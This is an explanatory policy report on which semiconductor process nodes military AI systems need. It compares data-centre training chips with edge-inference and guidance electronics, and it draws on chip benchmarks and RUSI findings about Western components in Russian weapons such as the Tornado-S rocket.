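# Do military AI applications need leading-edge chips or mature-node chips?

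## Chip generations and the parts of a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide weapons, fly drones, search surveillance footage and, in the last few years, to draft and summarise text with large language models. These systems run on semiconductor chips, which come in generations. A factory that opened fifteen years ago and one that opened last year both make working processors, but the newer one fits many times more transistors, the electrical switches that do a chip's computing, into the same area. Governments base policy on this difference. The United States restricts sales of the newest chips to China, partly to slow the Chinese military, and spends public money to bring chip factories home. Whether either policy makes military sense depends on which chips each military system uses and how old their manufacturing technology can be before the system stops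 working well enough.

### What a process node is

WikiChip's *Technology Node* defines a process node as a specific manufacturing process and its design rules, which are the limits a chip design must meet for the factory to be able to build it. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a newer generation, which generally has smaller transistors that switch faster and use less power.

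The number in a chip generation's name used to measure parts of the chip. According to Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, in the 1970s and 1980s it gave both the gate length and the metal half-pitch, which were about equal. The gate length is the distance that current crosses inside a transistor when the transistor is on. The metal half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one wire on the chip to the start of the next. Each generation cut both by about 30 per cent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon.

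In the mid-1990s the two dimensions began to diverge. Chipmakers shortened the gate faster than they shrank everything else, so transistors at the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node number. When Intel introduced its 22 nm node in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-pitch was 40 nm, and the thin upright fins that now carried the current were 8 nm wide. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who leads an industry effort to replace the system, told Moore that the node number had by then "absolutely no meaning". On the industry roadmap that Moore cites, the gates of a 5 nm chip are at least 48 nm apart.

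The label still puts chip generations in order, though Gargini is right about the geometry. Within one company's range, 5 nm follows 7 nm and packs transistors more densely. Comparisons between companies are looser. The 10 nm processes of Samsung and the Taiwanese firm TSMC, for example, had densities between those of Intel's 14 nm and 10 nm processes. The nanometre figure works roughly like a model year, and export rules, company accounts and military roadmaps all use it.

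### Where people draw the lines

Here, "leading edge" means logic chips of the 5 nm class and smaller, "middle node" means logic chips from 22 nm down to 7 nm, and "mature" (or "legacy") means chips of 28 nm and larger. TSMC counts its improved 4 nm variants in the 5 nm generation. According to Heise's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*, that generation includes Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are used in many AI data centres.

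Other sources define these terms quite differently. In *China is poised to dominate the market for legacy chips*, Lim (2024) reported that US export regulators class anything larger than the 16/14 nm generation as legacy. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) reserved "leading-edge" for nodes under 10 nm. TSMC (2026) sets the threshold for its "advanced" technologies at 7 nm. In *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress*, Hogan (2023) called chips advanced at 8 nm or smaller and legacy at 28 nm or larger, leaving the wide range in between unnamed. In *DoD Microelectronics Overview*, Shenoy (2022), the Pentagon's principal director for microelectronics, started "state of the art" at 22 nm and "leading edge" below 7 nm.

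A 14 nm processor is state of the art on Shenoy's slides but not leading-edge according to the National Academies. US export regulators do not count it as legacy, and in Hogan's scheme it is neither advanced nor legacy. Two officials who agree that the military needs "advanced" chips may therefore mean factories three or four generations apart, so any such claim needs to give the node size.

### Kinds of chip

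Node numbers matter most for logic chips, which perform computations. A central processing unit (CPU) runs general programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple calculations at the same time, which suits AI because a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has its circuits fixed for one job at the factory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that the buyer configures after manufacture, which makes it attractive to anyone who needs a few hundred special chips and cannot pay for a custom design. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists both FPGAs and ASICs among advanced logic chips, along with GPUs and certain kinds of memory.

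Memory chips hold the data that logic chips work on. The most common type, DRAM, stores each bit as a charge on a capacitor accessed through a single transistor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly. Memory has its own generations, separate from those of logic, and progress in one does little for a system limited by the other. Moore describes the connection between logic and memory as already a major bottleneck in computing. Chipmakers address this with advanced packaging, which places logic and memory very close together in a single unit with dense wiring between them. Data-centre AI chips use this method with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM that stacks several chips.

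The remaining kinds gain much less from a small node, and the reasons are physical.

Analogue chips handle signals that vary continuously, such as the voltage from a camera pixel or a microphone. Smaller, noisier transistors work well in digital circuits, which only have to distinguish a one from a zero, but they make it harder for an analogue circuit to preserve the exact size of a signal. Small transistors tolerate only low voltages, which leaves the signal closer to the noise, and two small transistors match each other less closely than two large ones. The capacitors and resistors around them hardly shrink, because their accuracy depends on their area.

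Power chips switch the current to a motor or step a battery's voltage down for the electronics. They must block tens or hundreds of volts and carry heavy currents without overheating. A transistor a few dozen atoms long would break down at those voltages, so power chips need larger ones.

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals of radars, jammers and data links. Transmitters need high power at high frequency, so designers often use materials such as gallium nitride instead of silicon. Smaller features help up to a point, because a shorter gate works at a higher frequency. But the gallium nitride devices on Shenoy's roadmap for radar, electronic warfare and communications had features of 40 to 150 nm. By feature size these are mature chips, though a country without the right materials and factories would find them hard to copy.

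Gregg Bartlett, an executive at the foundry GlobalFoundries, told Moore that density measures are useful only in "applications dominated by scaling" and matter less to the vast majority of the industry. His company had abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, so he had an interest in playing down density, but the physics of analogue, power and radio chips supports his claim.

### From the sensor to the data centre

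A reconnaissance drone that looks for vehicles uses several kinds of chips. Its image sensor turns light into a voltage at each pixel, and analogue circuits amplify that voltage and convert it into digital data. An onboard computer, made of logic and memory chips, runs the data through a neural network, which returns a location in the picture and a guess at what is there, such as "truck", with a degree of confidence. Power chips drive the propellers, and radio-frequency chips receive satellite navigation signals and maintain the link to the operator.

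Some work can shift from the analogue parts of a system to the digital parts. Radar and radio receivers traditionally lowered the frequency of an incoming signal in several analogue stages before converting it to numbers. With faster converters, engineers can often sample the signal directly and do the rest of the processing digitally. This simplifies the design and gives more of the work to logic chips, for which the process node matters.

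Running a finished model on new input is called inference, and doing so on the drone, missile or sensor itself is called edge inference. The chip must work within the device's battery, weight and cooling limits, and process each image before too many new ones arrive. The National Academies committee saw the military case for newer nodes in edge inference, judging that lowering the energy per computation is now critical for putting more intelligence into munitions, drones and other autonomous systems. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on how much computation the task needs, which the committee did not specify. Spotting a hot engine against a cold field takes much less computation than picking out one type of vehicle under camouflage netting.

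Before the drone can recognise anything, someone has to train the model. A neural network contains between thousands and many billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on example images, measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times, which takes far more arithmetic than a single inference. Large models are trained in data centres on accelerators, which are chips that specialise in neural-network arithmetic. Most accelerators are GPUs, and Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 series both belong to TSMC's 5 nm generation.

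Training produces a file that can be copied to thousands of drones at almost no cost, and each drone needs only enough computing power to run it. An old chip can therefore run a model that was trained on new ones. This makes it hard to name one kind of chip that military AI needs, because a single weapon may depend on a data centre for a few weeks before it enters service and on a much less powerful processor for the rest of its life.

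Large language models fit this pattern less neatly. The largest are far too big to run on a drone, so their inference also happens in data centres. But inference puts a different load on the chip than training does. To produce each new word, the computer must read a great many parameters from memory and does fairly little arithmetic with each. A chip with weaker arithmetic performance can therefore still run a language model well, and chip designers have responded to this. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has fewer computing cores than the H100 it derives from, but the Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for inference and for memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and logic.

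### What defence buys

Many of the chips in a military system do not affect who wins. In 2006 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, sorted defence electronics into three categories, which the National Academies committee revisited in 2024.

The first category consists of chips that confer no competitive advantage. The intercom in an armoured vehicle must work, for example, but a better processor in it would not help the crew fight. The second category consists of commercial leading-edge chips that the equipment's performance depends on, such as the FPGA in a military radio or the signal processor in a missile's seeker. The third consists of chips that only the military needs and that commercial suppliers do not offer, such as thermal-imaging arrays and the radio components of military radars. The committee judged that only the second and third categories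 affect technological superiority, and added that the Pentagon can no longer take its supply of the second for granted.

These categories don't correspond to the node bands. Much of the third consists of sensors and radio-frequency parts with comparatively large features, so a chip can be vital and exclusive to the military yet made at a mature node. The meaning of "leading edge" also changes over time. In 2006 it meant roughly 65 nm, which is now mature by any definition. A missile that entered production that year with the best commercial processor available may still be in production with the same processor, which is now a mature-node chip. The clearest current example of the second category is the data-centre accelerator, a commercial product made at the newest nodes that armed forces want for the same reasons as everybody else.

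On a briefing slide, Shenoy put weapons systems at about 1 per cent of chip demand. This apparently means US demand, since the same slide lists a wider market for secure chips, including banks, hospitals, transport and the power grid, at about 24 per cent of the US total. The 1 per cent figure is rounded, has no stated method and covers only weapons systems. Computing that the Pentagon rents from a cloud company would probably count as the cloud company's demand. Even if the true share were three times as large, defence would still be a minor buyer.

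Commercial customers therefore decide which nodes get built and where. TSMC took in 46.7 billion US dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. The 2 nm node brought in 8 per cent of its wafer revenue, 3 nm 33 per cent and 5 nm 28 per cent, so the leading edge as defined above accounted for 69 per cent. Nodes older than 7 nm accounted for 21 per cent.

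Fewer manufacturers make chips at the smaller nodes. Shenoy's chart listed about twenty at 90 nm, eleven at 32/28 nm, four at 16/14 nm and only Intel, Samsung and TSMC at 10 nm and below. It left China's SMIC out of that last group, although Hogan cites an analysis by the Canadian firm TechInsights that SMIC had been producing 7 nm chips since 2021. Including SMIC would hardly widen the Pentagon's options, because it could not rely on a Chinese supplier. The National Academies committee pointed out that advanced factories make their money on huge runs of a few designs, while armed forces order small runs of many. The Pentagon also needs several generations of chips at once, according to Shenoy, because it has old systems to maintain as well as new ones to build.

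A government deciding what to restrict and what to build faces two questions. The first is which node each military use of AI needs, considering the sensor, the onboard computer and the data centre separately. The second is whether domestic factories one or more generations behind could keep the armed forces supplied if a war or blockade cut off the newest factories, which are concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea.

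## What a smaller node changes in speed, power and cost

The smaller transistors of a newer node let a drone or missile do more arithmetic on the same battery. But chips made on the same node can also differ greatly in efficiency. In 2015 Google ran two kinds of 28 nm chip in its data centres, and servers with one did about fifteen times as much neural-network work per watt as servers with the other.

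### Energy per switch

Every wire and transistor gate on a chip stores a little electric charge. To turn a 0 into a 1, the power supply charges the wire, and to turn it back, the circuit drains the charge away. One such cycle turns this much energy into heat:

E = C × V²

C is the capacitance, the charge that the wire and its gates hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage. A smaller node lowers C because shorter wires and smaller gates hold less charge. Voltage has more effect because it is squared, so cutting it by 30 per cent halves the energy even if C stays the same.

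Chipmakers used to lower both voltage and capacitance when they shrank transistors. In the 1970s Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out what would happen if they reduced every length and the voltage to 0.7 of their old values. Capacitance also falls to 0.7. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often, so the chip can do nearly three times the work without giving off more heat.

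In *Architectures for the AI Era*, a talk on Google's AI chips, Jouppi (2025) dated the end of this pattern to around 2004. It ended because transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volt that designers take off the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Supply voltages have since fallen slowly, from a little over 1 volt to around 0.8 volts.

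If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch to only 0.7 of its previous value. The same area then holds twice as many transistors and gives off 1.4 times the heat, even at the same clock speed. Jouppi expects this power density to keep rising as long as chipmakers keep shrinking transistors.

Smaller transistors can still switch faster, but heat limits how much of that speed a designer can use. AI chips tend to have slow clocks. The Intel server processor that Google used in 2015 ran at 2.3 billion cycles per second, while Google's own AI chip ran at 700 million. NorthPole, a later AI chip from IBM, ran at no more than 400 million in IBM's tests on a military-style board. The AI chips are fast because they do tens or hundreds of thousands of operations in each cycle. A newer node mainly gives them room for more multipliers and memory.

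Memory matters because moving a number can take far more energy than multiplying it. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), representing a bit on the wires outside a chip takes several orders of magnitude more energy than representing it inside the chip. A smaller node does little to shorten the wires between chips.

### Operations per watt in real chips

Peak speed divided by power roughly measures how efficiently a chip does arithmetic. The 28 nm figures below come from *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which compares Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) with Nvidia's K80 GPU. Jouppi and Swing (2023) give the figures for a later TPU, and *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) gives those for NorthPole. For Nvidia's A100 and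 H100, the power figures come from *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) and the peak speeds from Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). The table halves those peak speeds because the chips reach them only when they can skip half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero.

| Chip | Node | Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Power (W) | Trillion operations per second per watt |
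|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 GPU (one of two dies) | 28 nm | 32-bit | 2.8 | 150 | 0.02 |
| First TPU | 28 nm | 8-bit | 92 | 75 | 1.2 |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 8-bit | 208 | 55 | 3.8 |
| TPU v4 | 7 nm | 16-bit | 275 | 200 | 1.4 |
| A100 GPU | 7 nm | 8-bit | 624 | 400 | 1.6 |
| H100 GPU | 4 nm | 8-bit | 2,000 | 700 | 2.9 |

The power figures are only roughly comparable, because NorthPole's and TPU v4's reflect typical use and the others are maximum ratings. Even so, the ranking clearly doesn't follow node size, since NorthPole, at 12 nm, ranks above the H100, at 4 nm.

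Number format explains part of this. TPU v4 looks hardly better than the earlier 28 nm TPU, but it uses 16-bit floating-point numbers because it is mainly for training, which needs more precision than inference. Jouppi and colleagues reported that 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and that 8-bit integer addition can take a thirteenth of the energy of 16-bit floating-point addition.

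The peak inference speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose about a thousandfold between 2012 and 2023. Nvidia attributes a factor of about 16 to simpler number formats and another 12.5 to complex instructions, which each trigger a whole block of multiplications and so reduce the energy spent on fetching and decoding instructions. The move from 28 nm to 5 nm contributed a factor of only about 2.5. Together these factors give a 500-fold increase, and skipping zeros accounts for roughly the remaining doubling.

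That breakdown probably understates how much smaller nodes contributed. Many of the design improvements needed the room that smaller transistors free up. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a 28 nm chip with that many would be several times larger than a factory can print in one piece. The thousandfold gain is in speed, and the gain per watt is smaller because the newer cards draw more power. Operations per watt rose by a factor of about 1.8 from the A100 to the H100, through changes in both design and node.

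### How far design can stand in for a newer node

Google began its TPU project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The TPU does most of its arithmetic in a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Numbers enter at the edges and pass from each multiplier to its neighbour, so the chip can read a number from memory once and use it many times. Control circuits take up only 2 per cent of the chip.

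Jouppi and colleagues timed the TPU on six models that represented 95 per cent of Google's neural-network inference. With each model weighted by how much Google used it, the TPU was 15 times as fast as a K80 die and 29 times as fast as Intel's 22 nm Haswell processor. TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as K80 servers. The TPU and the K80 are both 28 nm chips, so the node explains none of the gap between them. The comparison favoured the TPU, however, because the K80 did its arithmetic in 32-bit floating point and Google ran it without its faster clock setting.

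The TPU's weakness was memory bandwidth. On one of the six models, a recurrent network of a type then common in speech recognition and translation, the TPU was no faster than the K80. Its multipliers were mostly idle while parameters loaded from memory, and it reached only 2.8 trillion of a possible 92 trillion operations per second. The team calculated that the K80's type of memory would have made the TPU about two to three times as fast overall on the same 28 nm process, while raising the clock speed by half would have had almost no effect.

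The first TPU could not train models, and it needed a host server to send it instructions. It used 88 per cent of its full power at a tenth of its full load, because its designers had only 15 months and no time to include many energy-saving features. That would be a serious fault in a battery-powered device that is idle much of the time.

NorthPole goes further and has no external memory. Modha (2023), in *NorthPole*, an account by the project's leader at IBM, says the chip keeps the whole neural network in 224 megabytes of on-chip memory, eight times as much as the first TPU held. Most of that memory is spread among the chip's 256 small processing cores. It takes up a lot of silicon, because the standard on-chip memory cell needs six transistors per bit. At that rate, memory would account for about half of NorthPole's 22 billion transistors.

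IBM tested NorthPole on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that fits easily in that memory. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, IBM's paper in *Science*, reported that NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12 nm process. The trade publication The Next Platform identified the GPU as Nvidia's V100. The review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reported a fivefold advantage over the 4 nm H100. Together, these results imply that Nvidia's progress from the V100 to the H100, including its design changes, increased images per joule about fivefold on this task, compared with the 25-fold gain from IBM's design at a comparable node.

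*Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor* (Akopyan, Risk and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the NorthPole chip on a rugged circuit board of a standard size common in defence and aerospace. The chip ran Yolo-v4, a network that finds and labels objects in images, on 969 images per second at 73.5 watts, enough for 32 live video streams. The paper estimates 225 images per second, or about seven streams, for a system limited to 25 watts.

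NorthPole's energy advantage on language models depends on which GPU it is compared with and how that GPU is run. Appuswamy and colleagues ran a model with 3 billion parameters and reported that NorthPole produced 72.7 times as much text per unit of energy as the GPU with the fastest response, an H100. But the H100 was serving one request at a time, which is a very wasteful way to run it. The most efficient GPU in the test was Nvidia's 5 nm L4, handling 64 requests together. NorthPole was 2.2 times as energy-efficient as the L4 and produced each user's text 47 times as fast.

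Even the factor of 2.2 may overstate NorthPole's advantage. The GPUs used 16-bit numbers for the data passing through the network, while NorthPole used mostly 4-bit ones. The team measured NorthPole's power but assumed a fixed power figure for each GPU, which they acknowledged might understate the GPUs' efficiency. They attributed the result mainly to on-chip memory bandwidth and secondarily to the lower precision.

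The same memory limits the chip as models grow. At four bits per parameter, the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take up 4 gigabytes, enough to fill about 21 NorthPole chips. DeBole and colleagues' system uses 84 cards for this model because it also needs space for each user's text and other working data. A 120-billion-parameter model needs 440 cards in 28 servers. NorthPole also cannot train models, and in late 2025 IBM still described it as a research prototype.

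Modha concluded from the comparison with 4 nm chips that "architecture trumps Moore's law". The measurements support this for small, fixed inference tasks. But a good design can also move to a newer node, and Modha lists better silicon among the ways to improve NorthPole. A chip on an older node can therefore match newer-node chips only when their designs are less well suited to the task.

CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, put the case for newer chips more strongly, arguing that the same AI work can cost tens to thousands of times as much on an outdated AI chip or a general-purpose one. Google's comparison suggests that much of the penalty comes from using general-purpose chips. Age matters too, especially in large installations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely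 because of more efficient hardware. Over eight years that compounds to a factor of about ten. A gain of that size would affect the electricity bill and building plans of a data centre that runs day and night, but a seeker that runs for two minutes might not need the extra efficiency.

### Design costs and small orders

Military buyers often have economic reasons to choose an older node. The cost of each chip is roughly

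cost per chip = F / N + m

where F is the one-off cost of developing the design and its photomasks, N is the number of chips and m is the cost of manufacturing one. Photomasks carry the circuit patterns that the factory prints onto the silicon, and each set serves a single product.

The National Academies committee estimated that developing a chip for consumer electronics can cost up to a billion dollars. The table below divides that cost across orders of different sizes. It does the same for a simpler chip at an older node, assuming a fixed cost of 20 million dollars.

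| Chips ordered | Share of a $1 billion fixed cost | Share of a $20 million fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $200 |
| 10 million | $100 | $2 |

A phone maker that sells 10 million handsets can recover a development cost of 1 billion dollars by adding 100 dollars to the price of each. A missile programme that needs only 10,000 chips, one per missile, would have to spend 100,000 dollars per missile to cover the same cost, before manufacturing. An interceptor that costs several million dollars could absorb that if no cheaper chip were adequate, but a small attack drone could not. The committee judged that even an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 units would leave an order too small for modern chip development.

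Small orders also disrupt the factory. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), a report on the Pentagon's access to chips, explained that wafers move through a modern fab in batches of 25. One batch can yield about 100,000 chips measuring 4 mm by 4 mm, ten times what the missile programme in the example needs. The foundry still has to set up its machines for the order and assign engineers who could be helping a customer that buys millions of chips.

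Several customers can share masks and wafers, which makes prototypes and small batches cheaper. But they must all accept the same manufacturing steps and wait while a broker combines their designs. Each customer still pays for its own design work, which is often the harder part. The National Academies committee thought that the Pentagon would struggle to create competitive designs at the newest nodes even if manufacturing were free.

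Commercial firms with small markets face the same problem. The committee noted that some had found older nodes most economical, and that this led to a wave of investment in older types of factory equipment after 2014.

### Radiation, heat and long production runs

Lower capacitance (C) and voltage (V) save energy but also make stored data easier to disturb. A memory cell holds a bit as a charge of roughly C × V. When a fast particle from space or a nuclear explosion passes through the silicon, it knocks electrons loose, and the bit flips if enough of them collect in one place. In a dense chip, a single particle can flip several neighbouring bits, which makes the error harder to correct.

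Smaller transistors also have some advantages under radiation. Each one is a smaller target, and its thinner insulating layer traps less of the charge that builds up over years of exposure and slowly changes how the transistor behaves. Whether a smaller node tolerates radiation better overall depends on the process and the circuit, so engineers have to test each combination, and older processes usually come with more test data. Radack and colleagues found suppliers of radiation-hardened silicon producing small volumes on older processes. Radiation matters most for satellites and equipment that must survive a nuclear blast. A missile that flies for a few minutes at low altitude is exposed to very little.

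Heat affects a much wider range of weapons. Military electronics may have to work anywhere from −55 to 125 °C, and leakage current rises steeply with temperature. Current also wears out thin wires by gradually pushing metal atoms out of place, and heat speeds this up. The high power density of new chips makes both problems worse. But if a task needs a lot of computation, a newer chip may do it with less total power, which leaves less heat to remove from a sealed casing.

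Armed forces may buy and repair the same weapon for decades, which also favours older processes. Radack and colleagues estimated that a new factory stays at the leading edge for only about five years. It can keep making the same chips after that, but only while enough customers want them. If the factory drops the process, the weapon's manufacturer needs new masks and often a new design, and must then repeat the qualification tests. A mature process with steady orders from carmakers and industrial firms is therefore safer than a new one whose customers may soon move on, though some of today's leading-edge processes may also stay in production for a long time.

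### FPGAs and ready-made modules

Weapon designers usually avoid the fixed costs by buying a chip that someone else has already paid to develop. An FPGA is the most flexible choice, because engineers can change its circuits even after delivery. Its manufacturer spreads the development cost over customers in telecoms, industry and defence, so each customer pays only for the chips and the work of configuring them. If an FPGA costs 1,000 dollars, 10,000 of them cost 10 million dollars, a hundredth of the billion-dollar development cost in the example.

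The switches and spare wiring that make an FPGA configurable take up area and use energy, so a custom chip made at the same node would be more efficient. But a small programme can usually afford a custom chip only at a much older node, and a recent FPGA may perform as well as that chip or better.

FPGAs are common in such equipment, and IBM's rugged NorthPole board uses them even though its AI chip is custom. Akopyan and colleagues connected the chip to the host computer through an off-the-shelf FPGA from Xilinx's 16 nm UltraScale+ family, and a smaller FPGA controls the order in which the parts power up. The main FPGA uses less power than the one on IBM's earlier board, which helped raise efficiency on ResNet-50 from 571 to 612 images per joule.

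A ready-made module saves even more work, because it comes with the processor, memory and power supply on one board. Suppliers sell modules with CPUs, GPUs and FPGAs in the format that IBM used. A programme that needs a few thousand computers can buy 16 nm or 7 nm processors this way, even though it could never afford to design one. But commercial suppliers replace their products every few years, so the programme must either stock up on spares or test a successor. A standard board size makes the second option easier, since a new module can fit into the old slot.

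## Guidance electronics in missiles, rockets and bombs

Most guided weapons need very little computing power. They have to calculate their own position, the target's position and how to move their fins, and engineers settled the basic equations decades ago. The American JDAM kit, for example, makes an ordinary bomb steerable by adding satellite and inertial navigation and a movable tail. US aircraft first dropped JDAM bombs in combat in 1999, when the newest commercial processors were 250 nm chips.

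### How a weapon finds its target

Inertial navigation starts from a known launch point. Accelerometers measure the weapon's acceleration along three axes, and gyroscopes measure how it turns. The computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get position. Sensor errors add up too. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 50 metres after 100 seconds and 200 metres after 200. A faster processor can't remove this error, because it comes from the sensor.

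Satellite navigation corrects the drift. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite. The receiver needs four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the error in its own clock.

The computer usually combines the two sources with a Kalman filter, a method from 1960 that gives more weight to whichever source is more accurate at the time. For a single coordinate:

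new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the inertial prediction, and R is the variance of the satellite measurement. Suppose the typical error is 20 metres for the prediction and 5 metres for the measurement, and the satellite reading is 30 metres ahead of the prediction. K is then 400/425, or 0.94, and the filter moves its estimate forward by 28 metres. If jamming raises the satellite error to 100 metres, K falls to 0.04 and the same reading moves the estimate by only about 1 metre.

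This is enough to hit a fixed point on a map. To hit a moving target, a weapon usually also needs a seeker. An infrared seeker focuses the target's heat onto a detector. An active radar seeker sends out radio pulses and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, describes a missile that flies most of the way on updates from a ground radar and switches on its own radar only near the target. Much of the tracking then happens in a vehicle, where weight and power matter less than in the missile.

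Many homing missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation:

a = N × V × ω

The required sideways acceleration is a = NVω, where V is the closing speed, ω is how fast the direction to the target is turning, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile is already on a collision course and needs no correction. With V at 800 m/s, ω at 0.02 radians per second and N at 4, the missile must accelerate sideways at 64 m/s², or about 6.5 times gravity. A microcontroller, a small processor with memory on the same chip, can then calculate the fin angles, and power transistors drive the fin motors.

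The table gives typical nodes for the chips that do each job, though individual weapons differ.

| Step | Main chips | Usual node |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensing | Analogue amplifiers and converters, with a microcontroller or small FPGA | 130 nm or larger for analogue, 40–180 nm for digital |
| Satellite navigation | Radio receiver and digital signal processor | 28–180 nm |
| Infrared seeker | Detector array with an analogue readout chip | 130–350 nm |
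| Radar seeker | Radio amplifiers, converters, and a signal processor or FPGA | 100–250 nm for amplifiers, 16–90 nm for processing |
| Position filter and steering | Processor and memory | 28–180 nm |
| Fin control | Microcontroller and power transistors | 40–180 nm for the microcontroller, several hundred nm for power |

A full Kalman filter might track 15 numbers, three each for position, velocity, orientation, gyroscope error and accelerometer error. Multiplying two 15-by-15 matrices takes 15³, or 3,375, multiplications. If each update needs ten such steps and the filter runs 100 times a second, it needs about 3.4 million multiplications a second. The first TPU, a 28 nm chip, could do more than ten million times as many multiplications a second, though at lower precision.

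The amount of computation hardly varies from one guidance update to the next, so engineers can calculate in advance how fast the processor must be. A faster processor would bring little benefit, because the sensors and jamming limit accuracy.

### What RUSI found in Russian weapons

The best public evidence on the chips inside guided weapons comes from Ukraine. For the RUSI report *Silicon Lifeline*, Byrne, Somerville and colleagues (2022) examined parts from 27 Russian systems that Ukraine had captured or Russia had fired, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment. They identified at least 450 types of foreign-made component. Of these, 317 appeared to come from US companies, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*. The next largest groups were 34 from Japan, 30 from Taiwan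 and 14 from Switzerland, according to The Insider's *Crime and circuit boards*.

At least 80 of the 450 types were subject to US export controls, so more than 300 may not have been. Many were ordinary commercial parts. Dawn's *Western parts found in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, says think tank* (2022) reported that many cost only a few dollars and that Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, two American makers of analogue and signal-processing chips, accounted for nearly a quarter of the Western components. The oldest dated from the late 1980s, when the most advanced factories made chips at around 1,000 nm.

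The parts were cheap but not necessarily easy to replace. Byrne and colleagues explain that a Russian manufacturer has to justify each foreign component to the defence ministry by showing that Russia could not make it at a reasonable cost and that no friendly country sold a substitute. They conclude that most of the foreign parts were critical to the weapons. However, a manufacturer that merely preferred an American chip had an incentive to describe it as irreplaceable, which makes the rule weaker evidence for that conclusion.

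### The FPGA in the Tornado-S rocket

Tornado-S is a Russian launcher for 300 mm artillery rockets, some of them guided. Janes' *Ukraine conflict: Russian forces employ guided rockets* describes a guidance unit that combines inertial sensors with GLONASS, Russia's equivalent of GPS, and steers with fins on the nose. The rockets have a range of 120 km. According to Russian figures, half of them land within 5 to 10 metres of the aim point, while Byrne and colleagues cite 7 to 15 metres.

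Byrne and colleagues found an FPGA from the American company Altera in the rocket's gyroscope, and fast memory from Cypress, also American, in its satellite-navigation and computing units. *Inertial measuring unit of the 9M544 MLRS Tornado-S missile* (2024), an entry on Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's War & Sanctions portal, lists the FPGA's part number as EP2C8Q208I8N. EP2C means Cyclone II, Altera's second low-cost family, and the 8 after it means about 8,000 logic elements, the small configurable blocks that make up the chip. The I marks the industrial temperature range, which starts at −40 °C and so doesn't cover the full military range.

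Altera (2004) announced the Cyclone II family in June 2004 for low-cost, high-volume products, and Intel's *Cyclone® FPGA and Cyclone® V SoC Devices* lists its node as 90 nm. The markings on the recovered chip include 1801, which probably means it was made in the first week of 2018. If so, a rocket that entered production in 2016 contained a chip made more than 13 years after Altera announced the family.

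This FPGA has 18 built-in multipliers. At a modest 100 million cycles per second, they could do 1.8 billion multiplications a second, about 500 times what the filter in the example needs. In the Tornado-S, the chip does the narrower task of processing gyroscope signals. The gyroscope sends light both ways around each of three coils of optical fibre, and when the rocket turns, the two beams in a coil shift slightly out of phase.

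A different chip can do this work. In *foreign components in the russian tornado-s missile system* (2025), Defence Intelligence of Ukraine reported rockets with two such gyroscopes side by side. The Russian-made one used an Altera Cyclone FPGA. The other was unmarked but had seals in Chinese, and it used a microcontroller from Swiss-based STMicroelectronics.

Some of the rocket's electronics are Russian and even older in style. Hackaday's *Reverse-Engineering A Russian Tornado-S Guidance Circuit Board* (2024) describes a board made in February 2023 whose main logic is in three gate arrays, chips that the factory customises in its last production steps. Most of the world replaced these with FPGAs in the 1990s. The surrounding chips came from Soviet-era factories and had date stamps from 2018 onwards.

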